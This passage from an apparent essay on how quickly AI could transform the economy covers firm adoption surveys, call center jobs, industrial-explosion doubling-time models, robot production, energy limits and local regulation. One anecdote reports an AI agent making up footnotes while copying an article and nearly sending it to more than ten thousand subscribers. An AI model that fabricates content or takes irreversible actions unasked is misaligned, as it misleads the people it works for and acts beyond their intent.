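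Computers also show that buying a technology is easier than making full use of it. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times as much as buying it, after expenses like support and learning. Many firms used their new machines to produce better-looking documents without changing how people worked together.

### Why organizations might set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the current version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will.

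Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. The researchers ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. In their view, the lag isn't fixed, and a society could shorten it by reforming its institutions.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended tasks, where success is harder to check. When the group asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

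Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) uses ordinary office work to illustrate the problem. By February, AI had matched industry experts on GDPval, a test built from realistic job tasks, but its economic effects remained small. An Epoch AI researcher then tried the latest agents on three parts of his job. One task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, which usually took him about two hours. An agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

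Those agents are now out of date, and the researcher expected AI to manage all three tasks within a few years. But he didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would move on to whatever AI still did badly. For instance, if AI wrote better podcast questions in advance, he could focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

Whether a task is verifiable or open-ended affects AI's adoption as well as its ability. Suppose AI can do a ten-hour job almost instantly. If an employee can check the result in one hour, the firm saves nine. If checking takes eight hours because the employee has to redo most of the analysis, the firm saves only two. AI could therefore spread quickly through programming and slowly through management consulting, even if it were equally good at both.

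There is still little evidence that the gap in ability is growing. One round of rejected papers shows that the gap exists, but only repeated tests could show that it is widening, and Kapoor and his colleagues plan to run them. If AI becomes reliable enough at open-ended work that people stop checking its output, the gap will disappear, along with part of the adoption lag.

### Why AI might spread much faster

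AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption. They build the tools, know their weaknesses and can check much of the work by running it. AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic within 16 months, while American factories took thirty years to go from 5% to nearly 80% electric power. Writing code is only part of research, but the comparison suggests that AI companies could automate AI research within months of it becoming possible. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly hospitals or construction firms will adopt AI.

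A more general argument is that sufficiently capable AI wouldn't require much reorganization. Factory owners had to rebuild because motors worked best in a different kind of factory. But an AI that could read the company's manuals, join its meetings and ask for help when unsure could take over a job the way a new employee does, and firms already know how to train and supervise those. Today's systems need special products and redesigned workflows partly because they can't do a whole job, so their slow spread may be a poor guide to how fast better ones would spread.

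Erdil was unconvinced by this kind of argument. In the 2023 debate with Cotra and Kokotajlo, he said that even perfect copies of a productive human would take years to come into wide use. Such copies would have all of that person's abilities, including judgment on open-ended tasks, so if Erdil is right, better AI alone can't remove the lag. Employers would still have to learn what the copies were good for, decide how far to trust them with money and secrets, and find enough work for them.

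On the other hand, firms could hire some of the copies to help with these problems by studying company procedures, training managers and supervising one another. The "years" in Erdil's remark are also far fewer than the four decades that factories needed, so someone could accept the remark and still expect most office work to be automated within five years of becoming automatable.

New firms could also replace slow ones. A company that starts out with AI has no old workflow to redesign and no staff to retrain, much like a manufacturer that built its first factory in the 1920s. But it still has to win customers. A company with 1% of its market would take six years to reach 64% if its share doubled every year, or three years if its share quadrupled every year.

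That is quick compared with electrification, and several new firms could share the growth. Such rapid growth is most plausible for products such as software, where serving another customer costs little and customers can switch easily. A new bank or hospital needs licenses, buildings and a reputation, and in some places laws or organized resistance may keep it out altogether.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

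Many businesses now use AI, but most don't use it much. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a US Census Bureau survey that asks whether firms have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so later figures aren't comparable. On the new question, use rose from 17.3% of firms in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are well ahead, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts the figure at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees.

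Other surveys find that AI is more widely used, but not much more heavily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

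In the Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI hadn't changed their total employment, and the rest were almost evenly divided between increases and decreases. But most firms weren't using AI. If only users reported a change, the 4.3% of firms that did so would be about a quarter of all users. The answers are also noisy. Two years earlier, 5.4% of firms reported an effect, though only about 5% were using AI.

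Call centers should be among the first workplaces to change, because chatbots can already answer many customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that worldwide call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, the first such declines in data going back to 2009, and the latest decline was the steepest.

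This is probably an early effect of AI, but so far a small one. The decline averages about 2% a year, and at that pace employment would take more than thirty years to halve. By comparison, the chief executive of TaskUs, a large operator, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

Call centers and related businesses in the Philippines still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Companies may be moving work to cheaper countries while they automate some of it, and Philippine employment might have grown faster without AI. The article also cites a study in which AI helped support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. At that rate, a call center could handle the same number of issues with 13% fewer people, but it might also attract more business by charging less.

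Firms can shrink without firing anyone if they don't replace the people who leave. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that AI may be slowing hiring in the US instead of raising unemployment. Stanford researchers, cited in The Straits Times, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, largely because of weak hiring. If firms shrink this way, employment will keep falling for years after AI has taken over the work.

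The national figures are harder to interpret, because building AI raises output before anyone uses it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 building and equipping data centers had raised US output by about 0.3%. The effect was small because the country imported most of the equipment. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Both figures reflect extra spending and leave out any productivity gains from AI. Furman thinks such gains are beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and his colleagues at the Federal Reserve also judge the productivity effects small so far, and think the recent improvement in US productivity mostly began before the current wave of AI.

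Small gains overall could hide large ones at a few firms. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a conversation in which Furman divided firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it yet. Most haven't adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and become much more productive.

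Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve. It would explain why widespread experimentation has had so little effect on output, but AI could also be less useful than firms hoped. Tracking whether firms in the first group move into the third would help tell these explanations apart. Furman expects many to do so, but he forecasts productivity growth of only about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

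### Signs of a shorter lag

Rising use doesn't show that the lag is shrinking, because AI is also becoming able to do more. Suppose AI could do 3% of all work in 2022, 10% in 2024, 20% in 2026 and 40% in 2028. If it actually did 3% of all work in 2026 and 10% in 2028, its use would have more than tripled in two years. But the lag would be four years at both dates, and the share of all work that AI could do but didn't would have grown from 17% to 30%.

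A better test is to follow particular jobs. The lag would be getting shorter if half of all firms used AI for bookkeeping three years after it could do the work reliably and cheaply, but it took only one year for half to use it for the next kind of office work. Surveys would have to ask about specific tasks and how much of each AI does without supervision. In today's figures, a firm counts as a user whether one manager uses a chatbot for an hour a week or AI does all the work of its accounts department.

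Some changes would be visible sooner. Insurers might start covering AI mistakes on ordinary terms, or firms might let AI sign contracts and make payments without a person's approval. Call center employment might fall faster than workers leave voluntarily, which would mean companies were cutting jobs rather than waiting for workers to leave.

In early 2026, executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Gains of 5% or 10% by 2029 would mean that AI had become much more useful than they expected, that firms had learned to use it much faster, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking how much of the gain came from things AI could already do in 2026.

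## Factories, robots and energy

A company can copy an AI in seconds, and an insurer that hands its claims to AI needs little more than software and some time on existing computers. Self-sufficient AI and a thousandfold rise in energy use would need new mines, factories and power plants, however little AI thinking costs, and a power plant alone takes years to build.

The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would by itself dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone. If they are right, the time between automated AI research and very fast growth depends largely on how soon AI can run factories and how quickly those factories can multiply.

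### How factories build more factories

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the main limit on physical production has always been the need for human workers, who can't be manufactured. Robots would remove that limit. Factories could then produce both the equipment and the labor for more factories, which would produce still more, in a feedback loop known as an industrial explosion.

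Its speed depends first on how much a factory produces in a year compared with what it cost to build. Suppose a factory makes machinery worth its own cost every year, and all the machinery goes straight into new factories. Capacity then doubles in about eight months. (It takes less than a year because the new factories start contributing before the year is over.)

Construction takes time, though, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, from the series of technical posts behind Binder's essay, gives a formula for the effect:

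Growth rate = (yearly output / cost of factory) × e^(−growth rate × delay)

The last term is there because the factories that open today come from the output of an earlier, smaller economy. The formula gives these doubling times:

| Yearly output relative to the factory's cost | No delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| Twice | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
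| Ten times | 25 days | 3 months | 7.5 months |

Making factories ten times as productive would make doubling ten times as fast if they took no time to build, but less than three times as fast if construction took two years. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build one in three to six months.

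The loop also has to be complete, meaning that the system must be able to make every part and material it uses and carry out every step of assembly. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a study of a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself, calls this the problem of closure.

Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, growth wouldn't stop immediately. Production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to that task. But twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings. For production to rise a thousandfold with the same workforce, people could be needed for only one task in a thousand. Binder expects AI to have taken over the remaining tasks by the time they would limit growth. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about robots rather than a result of the calculation.

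Raw materials are less of an obstacle than they might seem. Mining makes up only about 1% of US output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing the economy much. Copper is one of the harder cases. The ore miners dig has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that miners in an economy ten times larger would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper, which would take more than three times as much equipment per ton of metal. But aluminum can replace copper in most electrical equipment.

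Oil is a more serious problem, because building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the reserves. Binder estimates that with a switch to solar and nuclear power at today's costs, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

### Estimates of the doubling time

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the number of robots and factories could double about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

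Binder reaches a similar figure for the robot stage using much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment it owns. Binder replaced all the workers in the 2017 tables with data centers and $30,000 robots, then calculated how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

After allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* puts the doubling time at 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they would in an emergency, and nine months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, doubling takes about 2.2 years and 1.2 years, respectively. Today's growth is much slower because Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment only replaces things that have worn out.

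These figures assume that robots use the methods of 2017, which companies chose when labor was expensive. A robot economy wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs. It would also have little reason to build a machine to last 30 years, since almost all the machines in use would be less than a few years old. Some older methods would become attractive again. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but used less machinery per ton of steel, which is a good trade when labor is nearly free. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates that changes like these would result in a doubling time of four to eight months.

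The first doubling would take longer than the second because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* estimates that if the country reinvested half its output and construction delays averaged half a year, energy production would double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later.

A listener to Forethought's podcast with Binder commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. This seems right, partly because people may not want so many factories. A commenter on *Part 1* asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder expects rivalry between companies and countries to keep investment high anyway. If two countries started out equal, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years.

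The other main worry is computer chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* takes its central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, about a quadrillion operations a second, from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 work. On that estimate, a $425,000 server and its share of a data center can replace about 130 workers. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing as the central estimate, each server would replace only one or two workers. At the $70,000 a year that Binder assumes per worker, the server would take nearly five years to pay for itself.

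Another commenter thought that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck even at the central estimate, because the industry is complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, but he hadn't studied the question in detail and said he could be missing a bottleneck inside a larger industry. A new chip factory takes about two years to build, so the last column of the table above probably applies until somebody learns to build them faster. The government's tables also record only what a chip factory buys, not what its engineers have learned about keeping the machines working.

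### How many robots there are and what they can do

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been growing:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
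| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot production is growing fast partly because it started from almost nothing. Most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, so the trend is a poor guide to what would happen if humanoids became useful.

Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The part most likely to run short is the reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. All the suitable reducers now made would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

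If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. These figures leave out any help from robots in building robots. For comparison, US fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after it mobilized.

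A robot running around the clock works about as many hours as four people, so replacing a billion manual workers would take 250 million robots. If factories made 10 million in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would reach that total in the fifth year. If output doubled only every three years, they would need about nine years. Both periods are fairly short, so most of the uncertainty is about when robots will be good enough to create demand for 250 million of them.

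Today's robots still fail often at simple jobs. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid in Google DeepMind's own tests succeeded 76% of the time when picking things up from a shelf, but only 46% of the time when picking them up from the floor. A factory would need a much higher success rate. Even at 96%, a robot that handled 100 parts an hour would make four mistakes an hour, and somebody would have to deal with them.

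Results for finer work were uneven. In the same tests, a robot with more dexterous hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. The hands were evidently strong and nimble enough to turn a bulb, so the harder part was presumably lining it up with the socket, which depends more on sensing and control.

General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. Anthropic found that they mostly fail at controlling the joints directly and do much better when they supervise a separate program trained for movement. None of the models it tested could control a humanoid without such a program, though the newer ones did noticeably better.

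Better software may also make up for crude hands. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* interviews a tester who chose household tasks he thought would require a sense of force, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Within months, robots were doing them with cameras and simple grippers, but only after a person had steered the robot through each task hundreds of times. That much training is practical for a job that thousands of robots will repeat all day, but much less so for a repair that comes up once a year.

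### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Self-sufficient AI, which is close to adequacy in AI production on Cotra's ladder, depends heavily on rare repairs. According to Planned Obsolescence, robots would have to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house the chips, replace whatever wore out, mine quartz for new chips and cope with surprises such as geomagnetic storms. In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten.

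In his discussion with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects the main problem is their brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from ready, especially the hands, and that durability and repair costs will hold robots back even after a prototype works. Six years earlier, he wrote about a company's sidewalk delivery robots, which already worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he knows of no major breakthrough they needed.

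Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable humanoids. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 100 million takes between 12 and 13 doublings, so Lee's range implies a doubling every 10 to 19 months. Denain and Rivière expect a similar pace for well-established kinds of robot, with a surge in demand making production double every 10 to 16 months. Lee's median of 50 years must therefore come mostly from the wait for a good enough prototype and from the jobs that robots still couldn't do afterward.

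Lee thinks many jobs will remain for people, because most companies would rather buy a cheap specialized machine that does 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Cotra asked whether an AI civilization might then get by with about a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and followed instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way at least a decade before it could do without people. But he thought it would need tens of millions of them, because if AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra guesses that today's AI also depends on tens of millions of people, so if Lee is right, the number might not fall much for a long time.

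Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on skills that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on these skills because automating chip production is profitable, and that future AI may be able to work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

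The first reply is convincing for the most valuable steps in making chips, but less so for the thousands of obscure products the industry also needs. For those, Cotra's argument depends on robots that can learn unfamiliar jobs quickly. If AI research produces that ability, self-sufficiency could follow fairly soon. Otherwise, companies would have to automate the jobs one at a time, and the interval could easily be decades.

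Cotra also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects such machines could take decades to develop.

Both would change their minds if robots improved faster or slower than they expect. Cotra wants to track the quality of robot hands and the number of people needed to keep AI running. Lee is watching the cost and repairability of humanoids, and whether companies buy many of them. If robotics advances quickly but humanoids remain rare, he will take it as a sign that people still have an essential role.

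### A power supply that doubles in weeks

With today's technology, energy is one of the slowest parts of an economy to expand. In Binder's model of a solar-powered economy, a power system takes about 1.6 years to produce as much energy as it took to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* works out how short this period could become.

The proposed solar panel is a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fix in place with steel staples. It turns 25% of the sunlight that hits it into electricity and lasts one year, instead of the usual 25 years. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and transmission lines carry it up to 1,000 kilometers. Making all of this takes about as much energy as the system produces in ten days.

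If nothing else held it back, such a system could double in about a week. Building the factories that make the panels, batteries and cables also takes energy, which raises the doubling time to 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise it to 16 days. For the four designs that Binder considered, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at each step.

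The panels' short life is a minor problem, because replacing the whole system every year would use only about 3% of its output. A more serious objection is that some of the technology is unproven. Nobody makes panels of this kind on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. More importantly, the calculation gives a maximum growth rate for energy alone. *Part 4* acknowledges that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could take longer to double.

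Living things show that physical growth can be much faster than any of this. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, and fruit flies can double their total mass in a few days. But algae can't generate electricity or send it across a country. A microscopic technology that had to do those things would face much the same costs as Binder's solar grid. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days for a technology that could do everything on the spot.

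### A thousandfold rise in energy use

The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, or 18 trillion watts, so the energy milestone is about 18,000 terawatts. How long the ten doublings would take depends on the pace:

| Pace | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|
| A doubling every 20 years | 200 years |
| A doubling every year | 10 years |
| A doubling every month | 10 months |
| Doublings of 4.3 and 2.3 years, then one every 20 months | 20 years |
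| Doublings of 4.3 and 2.3 years, then one every month | 7 years |

Energy use has risen about tenfold over the past century, so even the growth in the first row is faster than the historical average. The fourth row combines Binder's estimate of the transition with his estimate that an economy reinvesting half its output would double in 20 months. Both estimates assume today's methods of production. In the last row, technology improves enough after the second doubling for growth to reach the speed of the solar grid. The first two doublings then take about nine tenths of the total time, so even for a forecaster who expects monthly doublings, the timing depends mostly on how the process starts.

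About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, nearly ten times as much as the milestone requires. With the panels in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, covering all the land on Earth would provide about 6,000 terawatts, a third of the requirement. Covering the oceans too would bring this to about 20,000. The first eight doublings would therefore just about fit on land, if people were willing to live under solar panels and governments and landowners allowed it, but the last two wouldn't.

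Nuclear fusion or fission could supply the energy without using so much land, but nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and another 18,000 from reactors would add 15%. The planet would warm until it gave off 15% more heat. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, so the temperature would have to rise by about 3.5%:

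1.15^(1/4) ≈ 1.035

That is about 10°C, before counting melting ice or extra water vapor, which would make it worse. Solar panels add less heat because much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they still add some because they are darker than the deserts and ice they might cover.

This is why the energy milestone, a thousandfold rise, probably depends on building heavy industry in space as well as on ten doublings. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and machines far from Earth could radiate their waste heat without warming the planet. This could take a short or a long time, and we can't tell which from the doubling time of factories on Earth alone.

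### How hard the technologies are to build

Few people have tried to work out how long such projects would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) criticizes forecasters for thinking hard about how good AI will become but rarely about how difficult a given technology is to develop. For example, Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, but doubts that a shortage of brilliant workers is the only obstacle to building the spacecraft.

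It recommends a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State what AI can do, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI gives the self-replicating interstellar probe as an example of a concrete technology. Such a probe would land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. To study how people might launch such probes, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s probe design with a procedure for taking planets apart, then worked through the physics. They concluded that within decades humanity could start a project to colonize the entire reachable universe.

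Epoch AI would add explicit assumptions about AI to a study like this. Suppose, as an invented example, that the project needed 20 years of design and testing, then 20 years to build enough industry to take a planet apart. AI that did the design and testing a hundred times faster would cut the total from 40 years to just over 20. Cutting it much further would require machines that multiply faster, so their doubling time would matter more than the AI's intelligence. Binder's work on the solar grid is the only public study Epoch AI knows of that already takes this approach.

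Although people may be bad at predicting distant technology, some have correctly worked out what was possible long before anyone built it. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. It claims only that people can use such studies to find a plausible way to build something, which is easier than predicting when anyone will.

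Others object that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI replies that forecasters can start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too.

If the study found that a billion expert-level AIs would need 30 years to develop nanotechnology, a superintelligence might still find a quicker way that nobody had thought of. But anyone who still predicted it within two years would have to explain what the smarter AIs could do differently, and whether that would save time in design or in construction.

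## Local control, incumbents and expansion elsewhere

Local control is the power of those who govern or own a place to decide what people may build and use there. A city council can refuse a site, a regulator can keep a machine off the road, and a government can forbid a company to train a larger AI. Estimates of how fast factories and power plants could multiply assume that their owners have permission to build them. Most of those who hold local control are incumbents, meaning the firms, professions, owners and governments that had their positions before the change. Even if the technology for two milestones is ready at about the same time, incumbents can delay one milestone until decades after the other.

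### What incumbents can block

Large buildings are easy to block because they need approval for land, water and a grid connection, often from different authorities. If a project needs five approvals and has an 80% chance of getting each, it has about a one-in-three chance of getting all five.

People who live near a data center put up with the noise and may pay more for electricity, while most of the gains go elsewhere. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that local opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Of this, $46 billion was delayed rather than blocked, so most of the projects could still go ahead. The issue had reached national politics by the November 2026 elections, when candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills that they blamed on data centers, according to WilmerHale's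 *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

Safety regulators can stop a technology that works most of the time. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, so the decision also affected other states. The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The ban only partly explains why the cars left the freeways, since they also couldn't yet handle every situation there.

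Professional licensing reserves tasks for people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite laws that keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals unless people supervise it. Such laws would slow growth much only if they covered a great deal of work. If they reserved 5% of all tasks, output could still rise 400-fold by the earlier formula, with an elasticity of 0.5. But reserving even that 5% would postpone full automation for as long as the law lasted. A powerful medical profession might therefore long delay the point when AI does all work, while having little effect on growth.

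A company or country can also refuse to sell something that nobody else offers. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government has kept it from selling them to China. Data can be a key input too. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that courts could read intellectual property law so broadly that AI would be hard to profit from, which would discourage investment.

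Finally, a national government can limit AI development. Training the largest models takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce limits on training runs above roughly 10^27 operations for some time. If powerful AI then arrived late, people would argue about whether the limits or the technology had caused the delay. In the comments on the 2023 debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, one participant proposed checking the size of the largest training run in 2030. If it is about the same as in 2023, governments probably stepped in, but if it is many times larger and AI still can't do the work, the forecasts were wrong.

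### What weakens their control

A limit on training runs gets weaker as software improves. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates for computer vision, one that the computing power needed for a given result halves every 16 months and another that it halves every 9 months. After six years, a company that stayed under a fixed limit could get results that would have taken 23 times as much computing power at the start on the first estimate, and 256 times as much on the second. The government would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting ever smaller computers. The human brain runs on very little energy, so this could in principle continue until inspectors had to watch machines that fit in a house.

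When one local government rejects a project, another may approve it. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data center called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project on the same site under the county's rules instead of the city's.

Countries have the same problem. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England did little to slow the spread of its technology. The comparison fits AI models well, since a thief could copy them onto a few disks, but it fits chip factories less well because nobody can smuggle them and they need constant supplies from other countries.

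Companies can also buy consent. If a site is worth $10 billion to an AI company and the town has 20,000 households, the company could offer each one $50,000 and spend a tenth of the site's value. This works best when people object to noise or bills, and badly when members of a profession would lose their careers or people object to AI in principle.

New firms have no old jobs or equipment to protect, but most need the same permits as everyone else. They gain the most from going where few people can object, such as a desert, a special economic zone, the open sea or space. Distant expansion is growth in places like these, where incumbents have little presence.

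### One fast-growing place and the world total

If one permissive place grew fast enough, it would soon make up most of the world economy, whatever everyone else decided. Suppose a settled region starts with 99% of world output and grows 3% a year, while a permissive region starts with 1% and doubles every year:

| Year | Settled region | Permissive region | World | World growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
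| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 3 | 108 | 8 | 116 | 7% |
| 5 | 115 | 32 | 147 | 15% |
| 7 | 122 | 128 | 250 | 37% |
| 10 | 133 | 1,024 | 1,157 | 80% |

The permissive region overtakes the settled one just before the end of the seventh year. If it had started with only 0.1% of world output, it would have needed about three and a half years more. The starting size therefore matters much less than the growth rate:

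| Growth of the permissive region | Years to overtake, starting at 1% | Years to overtake, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 70 | 105 |
| 30% a year | 20 | 30 |
| 100% a year | 7 | 10 |

Shenzhen is an example of the slower kind of growth. China made it a special economic zone in 1980, and official figures put its average growth at 20.7% a year until 2019. Over those four decades, its share of China's output rose from less than 0.1% to only about 2.7%, partly because the rest of the country was also growing quickly. Permission alone made the city rich but had little effect on the national total. To dominate the world within a decade, a small place would need something like robots that build more robots.

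The permissive region in the example would also need supplies. Suppose it must import chips and other goods worth 10% of its output. In year 7 it needs about a tenth of everything the settled region makes. In year 10 it needs more than three quarters, which the settled region would never send. Cutting the need for imports from 10% to 1% postpones the problem by only about three years. A permissive region can start with foreign chips, but it can't dominate world output until it makes nearly everything itself. As long as it depends on foreign chips, the countries that make them can block its growth.

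Capital may be less of an obstacle. In a simple model from Erdil and Besiroglu, an economy can grow more than 30% a year if it saves enough to meet this condition:

Cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output saved)^(10/7)

They estimate that the hardware and electricity for an AI equal to one worker might cost $15,000. At that cost, a permissive region would have to save about 20% of its output to pay for its own growth. Many countries save that much, so the region could do so after the first few years. But if AI needed ten times as much computing power, the region would have to save everything it produced. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots.

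Security is harder to calculate. A place about to overtake the rest of the world would alarm its neighbors, and they could blockade it, threaten its power plants or invade. A zone inside a great power would have an army to protect it, but would have to obey that power's laws. Permissive places are therefore most likely to succeed if a major government wants them to.

An agreement that binds all the main powers could block this route. Not every country would have to sign, as long as those that make chips and chipmaking machines did. Erdil and Besiroglu expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They argue that AI offers far more wealth than earlier technologies, and perhaps an overwhelming military advantage, so governments would have strong reasons to cheat. They think regulation is unlikely to keep growth near its historical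 rate for decades, but they accept that it could delay explosive growth. A 15-year delay wouldn't meet their standard for preventing explosive growth, but it would still be the largest part of many intervals between milestones.

### Computers in orbit and a late start in space

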